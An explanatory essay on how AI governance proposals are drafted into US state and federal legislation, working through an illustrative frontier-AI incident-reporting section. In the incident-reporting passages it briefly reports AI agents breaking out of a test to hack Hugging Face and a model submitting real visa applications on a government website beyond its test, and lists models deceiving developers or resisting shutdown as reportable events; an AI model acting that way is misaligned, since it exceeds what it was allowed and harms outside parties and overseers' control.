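# How AI governance proposals are turned into legislation

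## From policy proposal to bill: the stages and the people

Legislative drafting is the writing of proposed laws. A drafter turns a policy into numbered sections that a legislature can vote on and a court can apply. Much of the published work in AI governance, the study of how societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence, consists of recommendations, such as that developers should test powerful AI systems before release. Nobody could enforce that recommendation as written, because a regulator would need to know which systems count as powerful and what counts as a test, and a court would need to know the consequences for a developer who skips it.

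The people who settle such points are often not the people who made the recommendation. They include lawyers on a legislature's staff or in a government department, and people who work for advocacy groups or for the companies that the law would bind. In the United States, most of this work happens in state capitols, because states have passed dozens of AI laws while Congress has passed almost none.

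### The stages

A bill generally goes through eight stages: proposal, drafting instructions, first draft, review against existing law, introduction, amendment, enactment, and rulemaking under the new act. People skip stages, combine them or return to earlier ones, but the list is a fair guide to who controls the text and when.

Anyone can make a proposal, and its writers are usually researchers, lobbyists or policy staff. The White House made one in March 2026 with *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Engine, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), called a "wishlist" for Congress. (Engine is an advocacy group for technology startups.)

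The next step is to write drafting instructions, which state the policy choices that the drafter will turn into statutory text. In the United Kingdom, lawyers in the responsible government department write them formally, often at length. In Congress and the US states, they can contain very little detail. A legislator's aide may send a memo, a short email, or another state's law with a request for the same thing. If the instructions leave out a policy choice, the drafter has to ask about it or guess.

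Official drafters, the publicly employed lawyers who write bills, usually produce the first draft. In Congress and most US states, these are legislative counsel, who are nonpartisan and draft for the legislature's members and committees (the office that serves the House handles thousands of requests in each two-year Congress). In the United Kingdom and many Commonwealth countries, they are parliamentary counsel, government lawyers who draft bills for ministers. An American legislator can also bring a text that somebody else wrote, and the official drafters then edit more than they write.

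The same lawyers check the draft against existing law, doing much of this as they write. They look for terms that other statutes already define, sections that the bill must amend or repeal, and conflicts with the constitution. State drafters must also consider preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. State AI bills currently carry an extra risk of litigation because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). An executive order does not by itself displace a state statute, but a lawsuit can stop one. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and a federal suit challenged its constitutionality. The Department of Justice joined the suit, a court paused enforcement, and in May 2026 the state repealed and replaced the act before it took effect,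 according to Engine.

A legislator introduces a bill by formally filing it, and becomes its sponsor. Committee members and staff then negotiate changes, which official drafters put into wording. Text can also move into another bill and advance there while the original bill stalls. The SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill on chatbots and minors, went into a larger package called the KIDS Act, which the House passed on June 29, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

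A bill becomes law when both chambers of Congress (or of nearly every state legislature) pass identical text and the president or governor signs it, lets it become law without a signature, or vetoes it and is overridden. Many bills complete most of these steps without becoming law. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, on January 13, 2026, but Steptoe still did not list it as law in August. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025. In California, ballot initiatives offer a way around a veto. After the governor vetoed a children's chatbot bill in 2025, its backers rewrote it as an initiative, which let them keep control of the wording.

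Drafting continues after enactment wherever the act delegates details to an agency, minister or standards body. Agency lawyers then write the rules, which can matter as much as the act. In October 2025 California's privacy agency issued regulations on automated decision-making under the state's existing consumer privacy statute. A business must now complete a privacy impact assessment before it uses such technology for a significant decision, and must answer a consumer's request to opt out within 15 days. The law firm Alston & Bird judged in *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) that the regulations significantly expanded the statute's reach. Colorado's legislators instead put comparable details in the replacement act itself, such as a 30-day deadline for telling people about an adverse automated decision.

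A law can delegate even its central definition to an agency. The AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026, a bill now in Congress, would require labels on political messages that contain substantially AI-generated material, and would have the Federal Election Commission write the criteria for which messages qualify.

### Six kinds of text

News coverage tends to use "bill", "act" and "law" loosely. These are the distinctions that matter for drafting:

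| Kind of text | What it is | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Advice in a report, usually without statutory wording | The White House's *National Policy Framework*, March 2026 |
| Model bill | Template text by any body, for legislatures to introduce and adapt as they like | The Right to Compute Act of the American Legislative Exchange Council |
| Uniform act | Text by the Uniform Law Commission, which asks states to enact it with as little change as possible | The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act (2019), on self-driving vehicles |
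| Discussion draft | Bill text that its sponsors release for comment before formal introduction | The Great American AI Act, June 2026 |
| Introduced bill | Text that a legislator has formally filed | The FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| Statute | Text that a legislature has enacted | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026 |

Only a statute is legally binding. Sponsors put the word "Act" in a title from the start, so it doesn't show whether a proposal has become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026 to collect feedback before introducing a bill, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Ten days later, the Washington Examiner was already calling it a bill in the headline of *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan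 AI regulation bill* (2026).

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill that its sponsors drew from the broader discussion draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft had covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation as well as catastrophic risk. The bill is narrower and sets duties for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, in tiers based on the developer's size. Those duties include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

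### How many AI bills become law

Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, counted 109 AI laws that 29 states had enacted in 2026 by July 1. The full-year figure must be higher. California had enacted none by then but has since passed several laws on chatbots and digital replicas, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

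Legislators introduce far more bills than that. The National Conference of State Legislatures had logged more than 800 AI bills in 44 states and Washington, DC by March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Around June, Engine put the number at more than 1,500 in 45 states.

It would be a mistake to divide 109 by 1,500, because the two counts come from different organizations with different ideas of what an AI bill is. For a success rate one has to go back a year, to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found that states enacted 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%. (Brennen's center counted 159 laws for the same year, which gives some idea of how much the definition matters.)

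Even the 12% figure overstates how often the proposals that most people in AI governance care about become law. Of the 136 laws in a slightly earlier MultiState count, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found that only 26 directly regulated AI companies. Using a different definition, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers. Some of the other laws require little. For example, Virginia's HB 797 of 2026 directs a legislative commission to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems.

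Congress is further behind, having passed only one of the 145 AI bills its members had introduced by about February 2026, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. That was presumably the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of notice. Steptoe's tracker, which is selective, listed no other enacted AI law as of August 3, 2026.

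### Why the wording matters

Once a bill is law, courts and agencies apply its words. They may consult the record of what legislators intended, but they cannot enforce an intention the text doesn't express. The binding text is in the operative provisions, which create duties, powers, rights, prohibitions or penalties. For example, a bill that opens with pages of findings about the dangers of AI may require only a report.

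States have worded the same idea differently in the chatbot laws of the past two years. Alston & Bird found that most states that regulate "AI companions" define them as generative AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple conversations. Idaho and Iowa instead regulate "conversational AI services", meaning publicly accessible chatbots whose primary purpose is to simulate human conversation. A public chatbot for small talk that keeps no memory of earlier visits would seem to fall outside the usual definition but within the Idaho and Iowa one, although legislators in all these states were worried about much the same products.

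Drafters can be precise when they want to be. The frontier laws of California and New York use numbers where a policy paper would say "powerful" or "large". They define a "large" frontier developer as one that has annual revenue above $500 million and builds models whose training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The second number is a compute threshold, which applies a law to models trained with more than a stated amount of computing.

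Looser wording leaves enforcers and judges to decide what a law means. Colorado's replacement act applies to technology used to "materially influence a consequential decision", and lets people appeal to a human reviewer to the extent that is "commercially reasonable". The state's attorney general, who alone enforces the act, will be the first to decide how much influence is material. Judges will decide after that, and they and the attorney general may well disagree. Federal judges already disagree over fair use, the copyright exception that Congress wrote into statute in 1976 and that AI companies now invoke for training on protected works. One judge in the Northern District of California likened such training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Another judge of the same court rejected the comparison and considered the harm that chatbots might do to the market for the originals.

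Summaries are a poor substitute for reading a law's text. Engine described Connecticut's new AI law as one that "regulates frontier model developers". Brennen found that Connecticut had taken only one frontier provision from California and New York, protection for whistleblowers at those companies. The law does not require these developers to assess risks, report critical incidents or undergo audits.

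### Where the first draft comes from

Bill text comes mainly from official drafters, uniform and model law bodies, and advocacy groups and companies. In systems with parliamentary counsel, official drafters write nearly all government bills. Uniform and model law bodies are standing organizations that write law for many jurisdictions to adopt. The best known in the United States is the Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers, judges, legislators and law professors appointed by the states. Advocacy groups and companies write bills to advance a cause or protect a business. A prominent example is the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organization of state legislators and private-sector members. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025) notes the council's activity in AI policy.

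Who writes the first draft matters because its wording stays unless someone gets it changed. A critic has to find the offending words, offer better ones and persuade the sponsor or a majority of a committee to accept them. The first drafter also has to decide many small points that nobody else has considered, and these attract few amendments. The Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, but they were all responding to a text that two members of Congress had put forward. Seven weeks later, part of that text was the basis of H.R. 9925.

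A law enacted in one state can serve as the first draft of a bill in another. CCIA, a trade association that lobbies on these bills, says in its guide *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that legislators often borrow ideas and legislation from other states. Brennen found that most of the 14 companion chatbot laws of 2026 build on the two that California and New York enacted in 2025. Illinois, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts as the third state with a frontier AI law, kept the transparency requirements of California and New York and added mandatory outside audits from 2028.

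This suggests that writing the first draft is an advantage, though similar laws can also come from legislators who want similar things. Going first also doesn't guarantee influence if the policy loses support. Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI statute, which for a while looked like the model for other states. New York's Senate passed a similar bill in 2026, but Connecticut gave up on the approach after two failed attempts, and Colorado itself discarded the text.

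## The choices a drafter must settle, worked through one AI proposal

Suppose a legislator wants to act on the recommendation that developers of the most powerful models should report serious safety incidents. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a version, according to the American Enterprise Institute. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in the US House on June 25, 2026 would add a federal one.

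After people agree on the idea for a law, nearly all of the drafting remains. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), because of a definition.

### The legal sentence

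George Coode, a nineteenth-century English lawyer, gave drafters a way to analyse a rule. He held that laws regulate relations between persons, either by giving someone a right or power or by putting an obligation on someone else. A rule therefore needs a "legal subject" (the person whom it affects) and a "legal action" (what that person must, may or must not do). It usually also needs a context (the circumstances in which it operates). *The Basic Elements of a Legislative Sentence*, a chapter of the Commonwealth Legislative Drafting Manual, still teaches the analysis with these three elements. *Reverse engineering legislation* (Ramage 2022) notes that Coode counted four, because he divided the context into the general case and any condition that someone must meet first.

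The recommendation does poorly on this analysis. Its legal subject is "developers of the most powerful models", which doesn't identify any particular company. Its legal action is "should report", and a court cannot enforce "should". Its only context is the phrase "serious safety incidents".

The manual also warns drafters about sentences that leave out the legal subject, such as "Notice of transfer must be given to the licensing authority within 14 days." It is unclear whether the buyer or the seller must give the notice. An AI bill that said "serious incidents must be reported within 72 hours" would have the same defect. The company that trained the model, the cloud company that ran it and the hospital that used it could each assume that another would report.

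### Drafting instructions

A drafter can fix the grammar without help, but the policy team must make the policy choices in its drafting instructions. Instructions with too little detail might read: "The senator wants the big AI labs to report serious incidents, like California but stronger." The drafter would then have to work out whether "stronger" means a shorter deadline, a longer list of incidents, a larger fine or all of these.

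Full instructions begin with the purpose of the reports, because other answers depend on it. If officials want to warn the people a runaway model could harm next, they need a report within hours, even an incomplete one. If they want to learn why safeguards fail, a thorough report after two weeks may be more useful. If the legislature only wants to know how common incidents are, annual totals would be enough.

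The instructions should then describe the existing law and state what has to change. They should specify who has the duty, what triggers it, what that person must do and by when, who receives the report, how careful the person must be, what happens on a breach and who enforces it, what an agency may settle later, when the duty starts, and how it fits with other laws. They should also identify the points the policy team has not decided, so that the drafter can offer options and doesn't settle them by accident.

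Borderline cases are often the most useful part of drafting instructions. A drafter can do more with "We want to catch a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test, even if nobody is hurt" than with a page about the importance of safety. Parliamentary counsel generally prefer plain prose like this to a ready-made clause, because with a clause they have to work out the intended policy before they can check whether the words achieve it.

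### A draft section

The following text answers the questions for an imaginary US state. It is the author's illustration, and no legislature has considered it.

> **Section 1. Reports of serious safety incidents**
>
> (a) A large developer must report a serious safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours after the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that the incident has happened.
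>
> (b) The report must identify the model, describe the incident and any harm, and state what the developer has done in response. A developer that lacks some of this information must report what it has by the deadline and send the rest within 30 days.
>
> (c) A large developer that violates this section is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each incident. Only the Attorney General may sue to recover the penalty.
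>
> (d) The Office may adopt regulations on the form of reports. The Office may also, by regulation, replace the number in subsection (g)(1) with another number from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>.
>
> (e) A developer that must report the same incident to a federal agency may satisfy subsection (a) by sending the Office a copy of the federal report within the 72 hours.
>
> (f) This section applies to incidents that happen on or after January 1, 2028.
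>
> (g) In this section:
>
> (1) "Covered model" means an artificial intelligence model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
>
> (2) "Large developer" means a person that trained a covered model and that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
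>
> (3) "Serious safety incident" means an event in which a covered model, during training, testing or use, causes death or serious injury, or enters a computer system without the permission of the system's owner.
>
> (4) "Artificial intelligence model" has the same meaning as in [the state's existing AI statute].

A real bill would be longer. Even so, nearly every phrase here reflects a choice that somebody could reasonably have made differently.

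### Who must report

The draft binds a company that "trained" a covered model. A sponsor concerned mainly with consumers might prefer to bind whoever offers the model to the public. In the table, the training version begins "A person that trained a covered model must report", and the release version begins "A person that offers a covered model to the public must report". For simplicity, every company in the table passes the revenue test.

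| Company | Training version | Release version |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model and sells access to it | Covered | Covered |
| Trains a model and uses it only in-house | Covered | Not covered |
| Sells access to a model that another company trained and gave away | Not covered | Covered |
| Builds a public chatbot on a model it licenses | Not covered | Arguable |

A developer could escape the release version by not releasing its strongest model, which is not what the recommendation's supporters intend. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research organization, recommends that reporting laws cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The release version also has an advantage, because the company that runs a model for customers may see an incident long before the company that trained it.

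A committee of the California Assembly added a revenue test to the state's frontier AI bill, SB 53, to avoid over-burdening startups. But revenue is a poor measure of an AI company's resources, because investors may put billions of dollars into a company that sells nothing. Under the illustration's revenue test, such a company would not have to file any reports, whatever its model did.

California's final text only partly fixes this problem. The reporting duty in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, binds every "frontier developer", with no revenue test, but a separate section on penalties applies only to a "large frontier developer". A company with a frontier model and revenue of $500 million or less must therefore report, but faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't. New York's RAISE Act has the same gap, judging by a detailed restatement from IRMI,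 an insurance and risk publisher. Legislators may have wanted a gentle rule for smaller companies.

The illustration applies only to a person that "trained" a covered model, so a developer whose first such model escapes halfway through training would not have to report the escape. California's act also covers a developer who has started training and intends to pass the compute threshold, but it defines the model as one that "was trained" with that much computing, so it is unclear whether a half-trained model counts.

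### What counts as an incident

California officials concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not reach the mandatory threshold in the state's law, according to GovAI. The act counts the loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

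The narrow wording was chosen in late amendments, which limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

The illustration would cover the hack, because a covered model entered a computer system without the owner's permission. It would probably miss another incident from 2026, which occurred while Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The website was open to the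 public and the department said nobody had compromised its systems, so it is hard to say that the model entered without permission. Anthropic still reported the incident to the government.

A drafter who wanted the law to require that report could add any event in which a model "acts outside its instructions and affects a person outside the company". That would cover the visa forms, but also every agent that emails the wrong customer, and officials might receive thousands of reports about trivial events. GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act goes some way toward this. It could require reports when a model tries to evade control or resist being shut down, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the bill.

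Drafters must also decide what a report should contain. California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The act does not expressly require a developer to explain the cause or what it has done to prevent a repeat, which are the details that matter most to officials who want to learn from failures.

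### When the clock starts, and how careful a developer must be

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, New York 72 hours and the federal bill seven days. When the period starts can matter as much as its length. California's starts on "discovering" the incident. New York's starts either on a determination that an incident has occurred or when the developer learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has.

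Suppose a company has a break-in on March 1. On March 4 an engineer sees logs that would convince any sensible colleague that an incident took place, but the company's safety team doesn't formally conclude this until March 20. In New York the report is due on March 7. In California it is due on March 19 if the engineer's reading of the logs counts as the discovery, or on April 4 if the team's conclusion does.

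New York's wording also has a small flaw, because it joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't say which one controls. Adding "whichever comes first" would have settled that. A court would presumably read those words in anyway, since otherwise a developer could wait for its own formal determination and the reasonable-belief test would have no effect.

The illustration's wording, "knows, or reasonably should know", goes further than either state's. If the company had never looked at its logs, the clock would start when a careful developer would have looked. This standard of care discourages deliberate ignorance, but it leads to arguments about what a careful developer does in a field with few settled practices. A drafter could avoid those arguments by requiring developers to keep and review particular logs, and GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve.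 The bill would then have to describe technical records that may look quite different in three years.

### Who receives the report, and who can punish

An earlier version of California's bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final act sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General alone can sue for penalties. Separating the two roles makes some sense, because a company may write more candidly to an emergency agency than to its potential opponent in court. The separation is only partial, though, because the act lets both offices pass reports to other agencies.

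If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to disclose it within 24 hours to whatever authority is "appropriate". That flexibility could be useful, but it means the company must work out during an emergency which agency to call. Naming one office and requiring it to alert the others would be simpler.

The illustration sets a penalty of up to $1 million, the same as California's maximum and New York's maximum for a first violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers, so it matters how many times the penalty can be applied. California's maximum applies "per violation", which leaves room to argue over whether a report that comes 30 days late is one violation or 30. The illustration's maximum applies "for each incident", so a longer delay does not increase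 it. That wording also leaves room for dispute, because a model that enters five companies' systems in one night might have caused one incident or five.

Naming the Attorney General as the only person who may sue also prevents private parties from suing. If the draft left this open, a company might ask a court to find an implied right to sue after a model damaged its systems. New York's legislators expressly ruled out such a right.

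### What waits until later, and what is already law

Few people would object to the illustration letting the Office set the form of reports, but many might object to letting it move the compute threshold, even within limits. Even a detailed statute leaves many decisions to the people who carry it out. More than a year after California enacted SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still lists, among the design choices facing the state, which companies such policies should cover and how officials should triage incident information.

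A drafter setting a start date must decide when the duty begins and which events it covers. California's act took effect about three months after the governor signed it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The illustration covers incidents that "happen" on or after its start date, so a developer that learns in February 2028 of a break-in from December 2027 would not have to report it. Replacing "happen" with "come to the developer's attention" would require the developer to report it.

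The last question is how the bill fits with existing law, though a drafter has to consider this from the beginning. A single break-in may also require notices under data-breach laws, and OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face hack. According to Hoefer, the White House's new AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a federal reporting process. A state drafter now has to allow for a federal process whose details may change after the state bill passes.

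California and New York both did this with an equivalence clause. The state agency may designate a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal rule then complies with the state rule by following the federal one. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California doesn't, so its officials could in principle stop learning about incidents once a federal system exists. The illustration takes New York's approach.

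A drafter can easily miss some constraints without a lawyer who knows the state's law. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state constitution requires a statute that limits public access to include findings on the interest it protects and why that interest needs protection, so the act ends with a paragraph of those findings. A drafter who copied the exemption from another state's law could well leave them out.

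### Defining artificial intelligence

The illustration borrows its definition of an AI model from an existing statute, and such statutes mostly borrow theirs too, many from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's current definition, from 2023, describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition in the European Union's AI Act is very close to it. SB 53 describes a model as able to "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and California legislators had used practically the same definition in SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

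The California text shows how a phrase can lose its original meaning when it is copied from one document to another. The OECD says that different AI systems vary in their autonomy. California's definition requires a system "that varies in its level of autonomy", which literally means that each system's own level must vary. Courts are unlikely to read it literally.

A definition in this family covers spam filters and film recommendations as well as the largest chatbots. That breadth does little harm if other definitions narrow it. SB 53 starts with "artificial intelligence model" and narrows it to "foundation model" (trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks). It then uses a compute threshold to define "frontier model" and a revenue threshold to define "large frontier developer". If a drafter attached the reporting duty directly to the broad term, the law could cover a small business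 with a faulty recommendation system.

Another technique is to list uses. Annex III of the EU's AI Act names areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and systems for many purposes in those areas count as high-risk. This works when the concern is a particular kind of decision, because someone refused a mortgage is harmed whether the software was large or small. It is much less suited to reporting incidents at the frontier, such as the hack of Hugging Face by AI agents, which involved no decision about anyone's job or loan.

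A bill can also set its threshold in dollars. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers a developer if its total spending over the past year reached $100 million and its spending on any one model reached $5 million, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Accountants can check spending more easily than outsiders can check computing. But if chips become cheaper, a developer could train an equally capable model next year for less than the threshold. SB 1047 used both tests, requiring 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a training cost above $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

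### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A common rule of thumb estimates the computing needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

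Training a model with one trillion parameters (10<sup>12</sup>) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) would take an estimated 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations. That is 10% below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and would exceed the threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

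A model's total parameter count can overstate the computation used to train it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, far below the threshold. This is a good reason for a statute to define the threshold by operations and not by model size.

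Developers also keep training a model after the main run. They fine-tune it on selected examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Suppose the developer of the 15-trillion-token model spends another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on this:

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
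| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The model is covered only if the law counts every stage of training rather than just the main run, as SB 53 and the illustration both do. Counting only the main run would have given developers a reason to shift work into the later stages, where a model learns much of what makes it useful as an agent.

Counting all of a model's training makes it unclear who the developer is when two companies are involved. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the total passes 10<sup>26</sup> and the model appears to be a "frontier model" under California's act. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. On one reading, neither company did, so the model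 has no frontier developer and nobody must report what it does. On another, the second company's total includes the original run, because the act includes that run in the count. The illustration, which says only "a person that trained a covered model", is no clearer. A drafter could add a sentence such as "A person that further trains a model is treated as having carried out all of its earlier training." That would treat a startup's modest addition to someone else's model like a giant training run, although the revenue test would excuse most startups from reporting.

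Compute thresholds are appealing because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. Outsiders have a harder time because developers often do not publish the figures. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models were above California's line, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A threshold also does not directly measure danger. A developer may find a better method and train a more capable model with less computing, or deliberately stop at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

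### Definitions as a graph

The illustration has four defined terms. Some bills have dozens, many of which depend on one another, so editing one can affect text several pages away. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University released in January 2026, treats a bill's definitions as a directed graph. Each defined term is a point, and an arrow runs from one term to another if the first term's definition uses the second.

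Software can then look for cycles, where the arrows lead back to the start. The researchers found one in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress. The bill defined "process" by reference to "personal data", excluded "de-identified data" from "personal data", and relied on "process" to define "de-identified data". Drafters could easily fix this by deleting the reference to personal data from the definition of "process" and specifying which data they mean wherever the bill uses that word. The cycle was mostly just untidy, because a reader could understand "process" from the rest of its definition (analyzing, storing, using and so on).

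The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on credit reports and background checks, has a more serious cycle. Information is a "consumer report" only if a "consumer reporting agency" communicates it, and a business is a "consumer reporting agency" only if it assembles information in order to furnish "consumer reports". Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, have used these definitions to argue that they are not such agencies, do not sell such reports, and so need not follow some of the law's requirements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has acknowledged the circularity. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger as a loophole that leaves some conduct or businesses outside a law's requirements. A fair test is whether someone can use each definition to escape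 the other. If at least one term has a meaning that stands on its own, the cycle probably needs only tidying.

Counting arrows shows which definitions the others depend on most. In the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a bill with 60 defined terms, 36 other definitions use "individual" and 26 use "covered data". "Sensitive covered data" has the most outgoing arrows, to 18 other terms, so it is complicated and deserves a careful check. The same count is easy to do by hand for SB 53, where five of the 11 other definitions in the main chapter use "frontier model" directly and two more depend on it through another term. Changing the compute threshold in that definition therefore also changes the meaning of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

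The method finds references but cannot judge whether words are clear. "Clear and conspicuous" has no outgoing arrows in the privacy bill, and the researchers warn that such a term may be underspecified. A graph of one chapter would also miss a problem in SB 53, which defines "critical safety incident" differently in its chapters on incident reporting and whistleblowers. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts in the reporting chapter if it leads to death or bodily injury, while in the whistleblower chapter property damage is enough. The whistleblower definition helps determine which employees the act protects, so the difference could affect whether someone is covered. An amendment seems to have changed one chapter and missed the other, though the drafters may have intended the difference.

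### Fixed numbers or delegated updating

Any numerical threshold in a statute will become outdated. If leading developers use four times as much computing each year, a model trained with a sixteenth of the threshold today would have a successor at the threshold in two years, and a rule meant for a few exceptional models would cover many ordinary ones. Better training methods create the opposite problem, because dangerous abilities could appear in models below the threshold. In SB 53, California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that additional legislation may then be necessary.

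An earlier version included a quicker remedy, which let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Under the final act, the Department of Technology must instead recommend updates to the legislature every year, beginning by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify it.

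These criteria are sensible, but the department can only recommend a new threshold, and legislators could ignore the recommendation. If the department proposed a threshold at the end of 2026 and legislators passed an ordinary bill in 2027, the number would change in January 2028. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act would instead let the Commerce Department set the criteria for which models are covered, according to InternetUA. That is faster in theory, but members of Congress would vote for the duty without knowing whom it binds, and a later administration could set the criteria so high that no developer meets them.

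Governors can push agencies to act too. In September 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). But a statute must authorize any agency rule that binds companies, and a governor's order cannot restore a power that the legislature removed from a bill.

A fixed number is easiest to defend when the law is new, because developers can plan around it, opponents know what they are agreeing to, and the law works without waiting for an agency to complete a rulemaking. The case for letting an agency set the number grows stronger every year after that. The illustration tries to combine the two by fixing 10<sup>26</sup> in the text and letting the Office raise or lower it by up to a factor of ten. These limits give a court a clear boundary to enforce and stop an agency from quietly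 raising the threshold until the law covers almost no models. But the Office still could not lower the threshold far enough to cover a capable model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a sponsor short of votes might find, as California's sponsor did, that the power to update the number is among the first things opponents ask to remove.

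## Legislative counsel in Congress and the US states

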